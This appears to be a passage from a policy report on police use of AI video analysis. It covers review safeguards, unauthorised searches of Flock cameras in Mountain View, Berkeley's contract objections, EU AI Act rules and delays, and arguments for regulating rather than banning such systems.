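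Human review works best on mistakes that a reviewer can see in the clip within seconds, such as a crisp packet taken for a gun, if the reviewer can also stop the response. It works less well on plausible errors, such as a wrong account of who spoke first. It can't catch events the software missed, because reviewers see only what the software passes on.

### What each safeguard can prevent

| Safeguard | What it can prevent | What it leaves open |
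|---|---|---|
| A link from every summary sentence to its moment in the video | Invented events, if the reader clicks | Anything the summary omits |
| Keeping the first AI draft | Disputes over who wrote a false statement | The false statement itself |
| Search logs open to outside auditors | Repeated private misuse | One harmful search with a plausible reason |
| Warrants for some searches | Long tracking of a known person without good cause | Searches for people the police can't yet name |
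| Short retention | Searches that reach back months | Searches in the first days, and saved copies |
| Bans on some queries | Casual searches by race, religion or politics | The same search in other words |
| Approval by the local council | Purchases that nobody debated | Changes the supplier makes after the vote |

Mustafa and Husain warn that a link can make a wrong claim look as if somebody had checked it, but they did not measure how reviewers behave when they have a link.

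Short retention periods limit auditors as well as police. If an operator deletes footage after seven days, auditors have to draw their sample within that week. The deletion rule should also cover captions. Otherwise, a caption such as "a man in a grey hoodie tries a car door" stays in the index with no footage to check it against.

Access logs help limit misuse only if someone reads them. In Mountain View, California, more than 250 other agencies ran about 600,000 unauthorised searches of the city's Flock cameras over more than a year, according to *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026), by the board that oversees the police in nearby Berkeley. The board writes that Flock had switched on a statewide search setting without telling the city. As in Plano, most of the searches were probably looking for things in other places, but Mountain View could have found them at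 any time by reading its own access logs. After it found out, the police chief turned off all 30 cameras and the council ended the contract. The board wants Berkeley's police to audit their logs at least monthly and report the results to it.

The contract that Flock offered Berkeley shows how little control a council may have after it votes. Flock could upgrade the platform without the city's consent, and the board blames that kind of clause for the change in Mountain View. The contract capped Flock's liability at a year's fees, about $65,000 to $80,000 per programme. At the upper figure, compensation for 600,000 unauthorised searches would be about 13 cents each. The city could leave early only if Flock went out of business or if the city proved a serious breach that Flock had failed to fix within 30 days.

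The board accepted that buying plate readers, cameras and drones from one supplier, Flock, would probably make police work easier. But it asked the council to delay its vote because the board had received the contract less than 27 hours before its own meeting. It also asked for a clause requiring Flock to get the city's written consent before changing who can search the data. The clause would give the city more control than the vote alone, because the city would have to approve each change.

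### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act bans a few uses of AI and sets requirements for a list of high-risk ones. Its strictest rules on video concern remote biometric identification, which means comparing a person's face, gait or other bodily features with a database without that person's active involvement.

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned police from using live biometric identification in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of certain serious crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to locate suspects in serious crimes that the Act lists.

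The rules on recorded footage are looser. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains them with examples:

- Police know who robbed a shop and want to trace him by his face through a station's recordings. They need authorisation from a judge or from an authority whose decision binds them, and must ask for it no later than 48 hours after they start. If the answer is no, they must stop and delete the results.
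- Police have a clear picture of an unknown attacker and compare it with their database to find a name. They need no authorisation.
- Police run face recognition on everyone who passed the city-centre cameras over a weekend, to see who turns up. The Act forbids this.

Police also may not take a decision with adverse legal effects on someone because of a match alone, and they must document every use.

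The EU AI Act's high-risk list includes any permitted remote biometric identification, emotion recognition, and software that uses people's physical features to sort them by sensitive traits such as ethnic origin. For police, it also includes profiling and software that judges whether evidence is reliable, such as deepfake detectors. Suppliers of these systems must meet requirements on accuracy and human oversight. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) examines one of these requirements, which is to help the people overseeing a system stay aware of automation bias. Adding a human reviewer is not enough to take a system off the list.

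These duties are not yet in force. The duties for uses on the high-risk list were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed them to 2 December 2027. It also delayed the duties for AI in certain products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The rules on police searches of recorded footage are in the same part of the Act as the high-risk list duties, so they also apply from December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

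Late technical standards are one reason for the delay. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard for high-risk systems by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

Most of the software that turns video into text will escape these duties even then. The Commission's draft places the following outside the high-risk list:

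- searching video by meaning, indexing, and transcription
- following a suspect across cameras by clothing colour and body outline
- reading number plates
- detecting weapons and abandoned parcels
- detecting unusual behaviour, such as running, raised arms or a fighting stance

Software that summarises a council meeting or describes a doorbell clip is not on the list either. Other laws, including data protection law, still apply to all of these. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission expects to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software.

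A tool like Flock's OS Investigate, which uses a pattern of movement to find people's names and relatives, would probably count as profiling if European police used it. Searches for people who resemble someone selected in a video are harder to classify. Such a search is outside the high-risk list if its embedding stores only clothes and outline, but it may be biometric identification if the embedding also stores the face or the way someone walks. The embedding is a list of numbers, and nobody can tell by reading it which of these it stores, but an auditor could film ten volunteers, have them change all their clothes, and check whether the search still finds them.

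### Regulate or prohibit?

One argument for regulating these systems instead of banning them is that they could help protect the public from the police. In London's year-long trial of body cameras, which Mustafa and Husain cite, 814 officers recorded 12,212 hours of video. One person would need about 300 working weeks to watch it, so supervisors mostly look at recordings after a complaint or a serious incident. With software that finds every use of force, they could also check incidents that nobody complained about. A ban would prevent both these checks and quick searches for missing children. It might also push investigators towards general chatbots that keep no log a city can inspect.

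The same researchers note the weakness in this argument. Police hold the footage, the software's output and the logs, while defendants and complainants see only what police disclose. A department that buys the software to check its officers can also use it to monitor the public.

Opponents can point out that most of the safeguards work only while the operator wants them to. A supplier can change a setting overnight, and legislators can extend a trial, as the French parliament did. Testing doesn't resolve their objection either, because it can show that software is too inaccurate to use, but more accurate software is better at following people who have done nothing wrong. Supporters can reply that this argument would also rule out looking for a stolen car.

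Much of this disagreement disappears if the ban covers one kind of search instead of the whole technology. A search for one robber on one night starts from a crime, while a search for everyone who was at a mosque on Friday starts from a place and finds almost only innocent people. No gain in accuracy would make the second search acceptable. The AI Act makes roughly this distinction for face recognition. From December 2027, police may not run face recognition on everyone in the recordings of a demonstration when they have no suspect. Under the Commission's draft, searching the same recordings for everyone carrying a placard would not be biometric identification, so the rule would not prohibit it.
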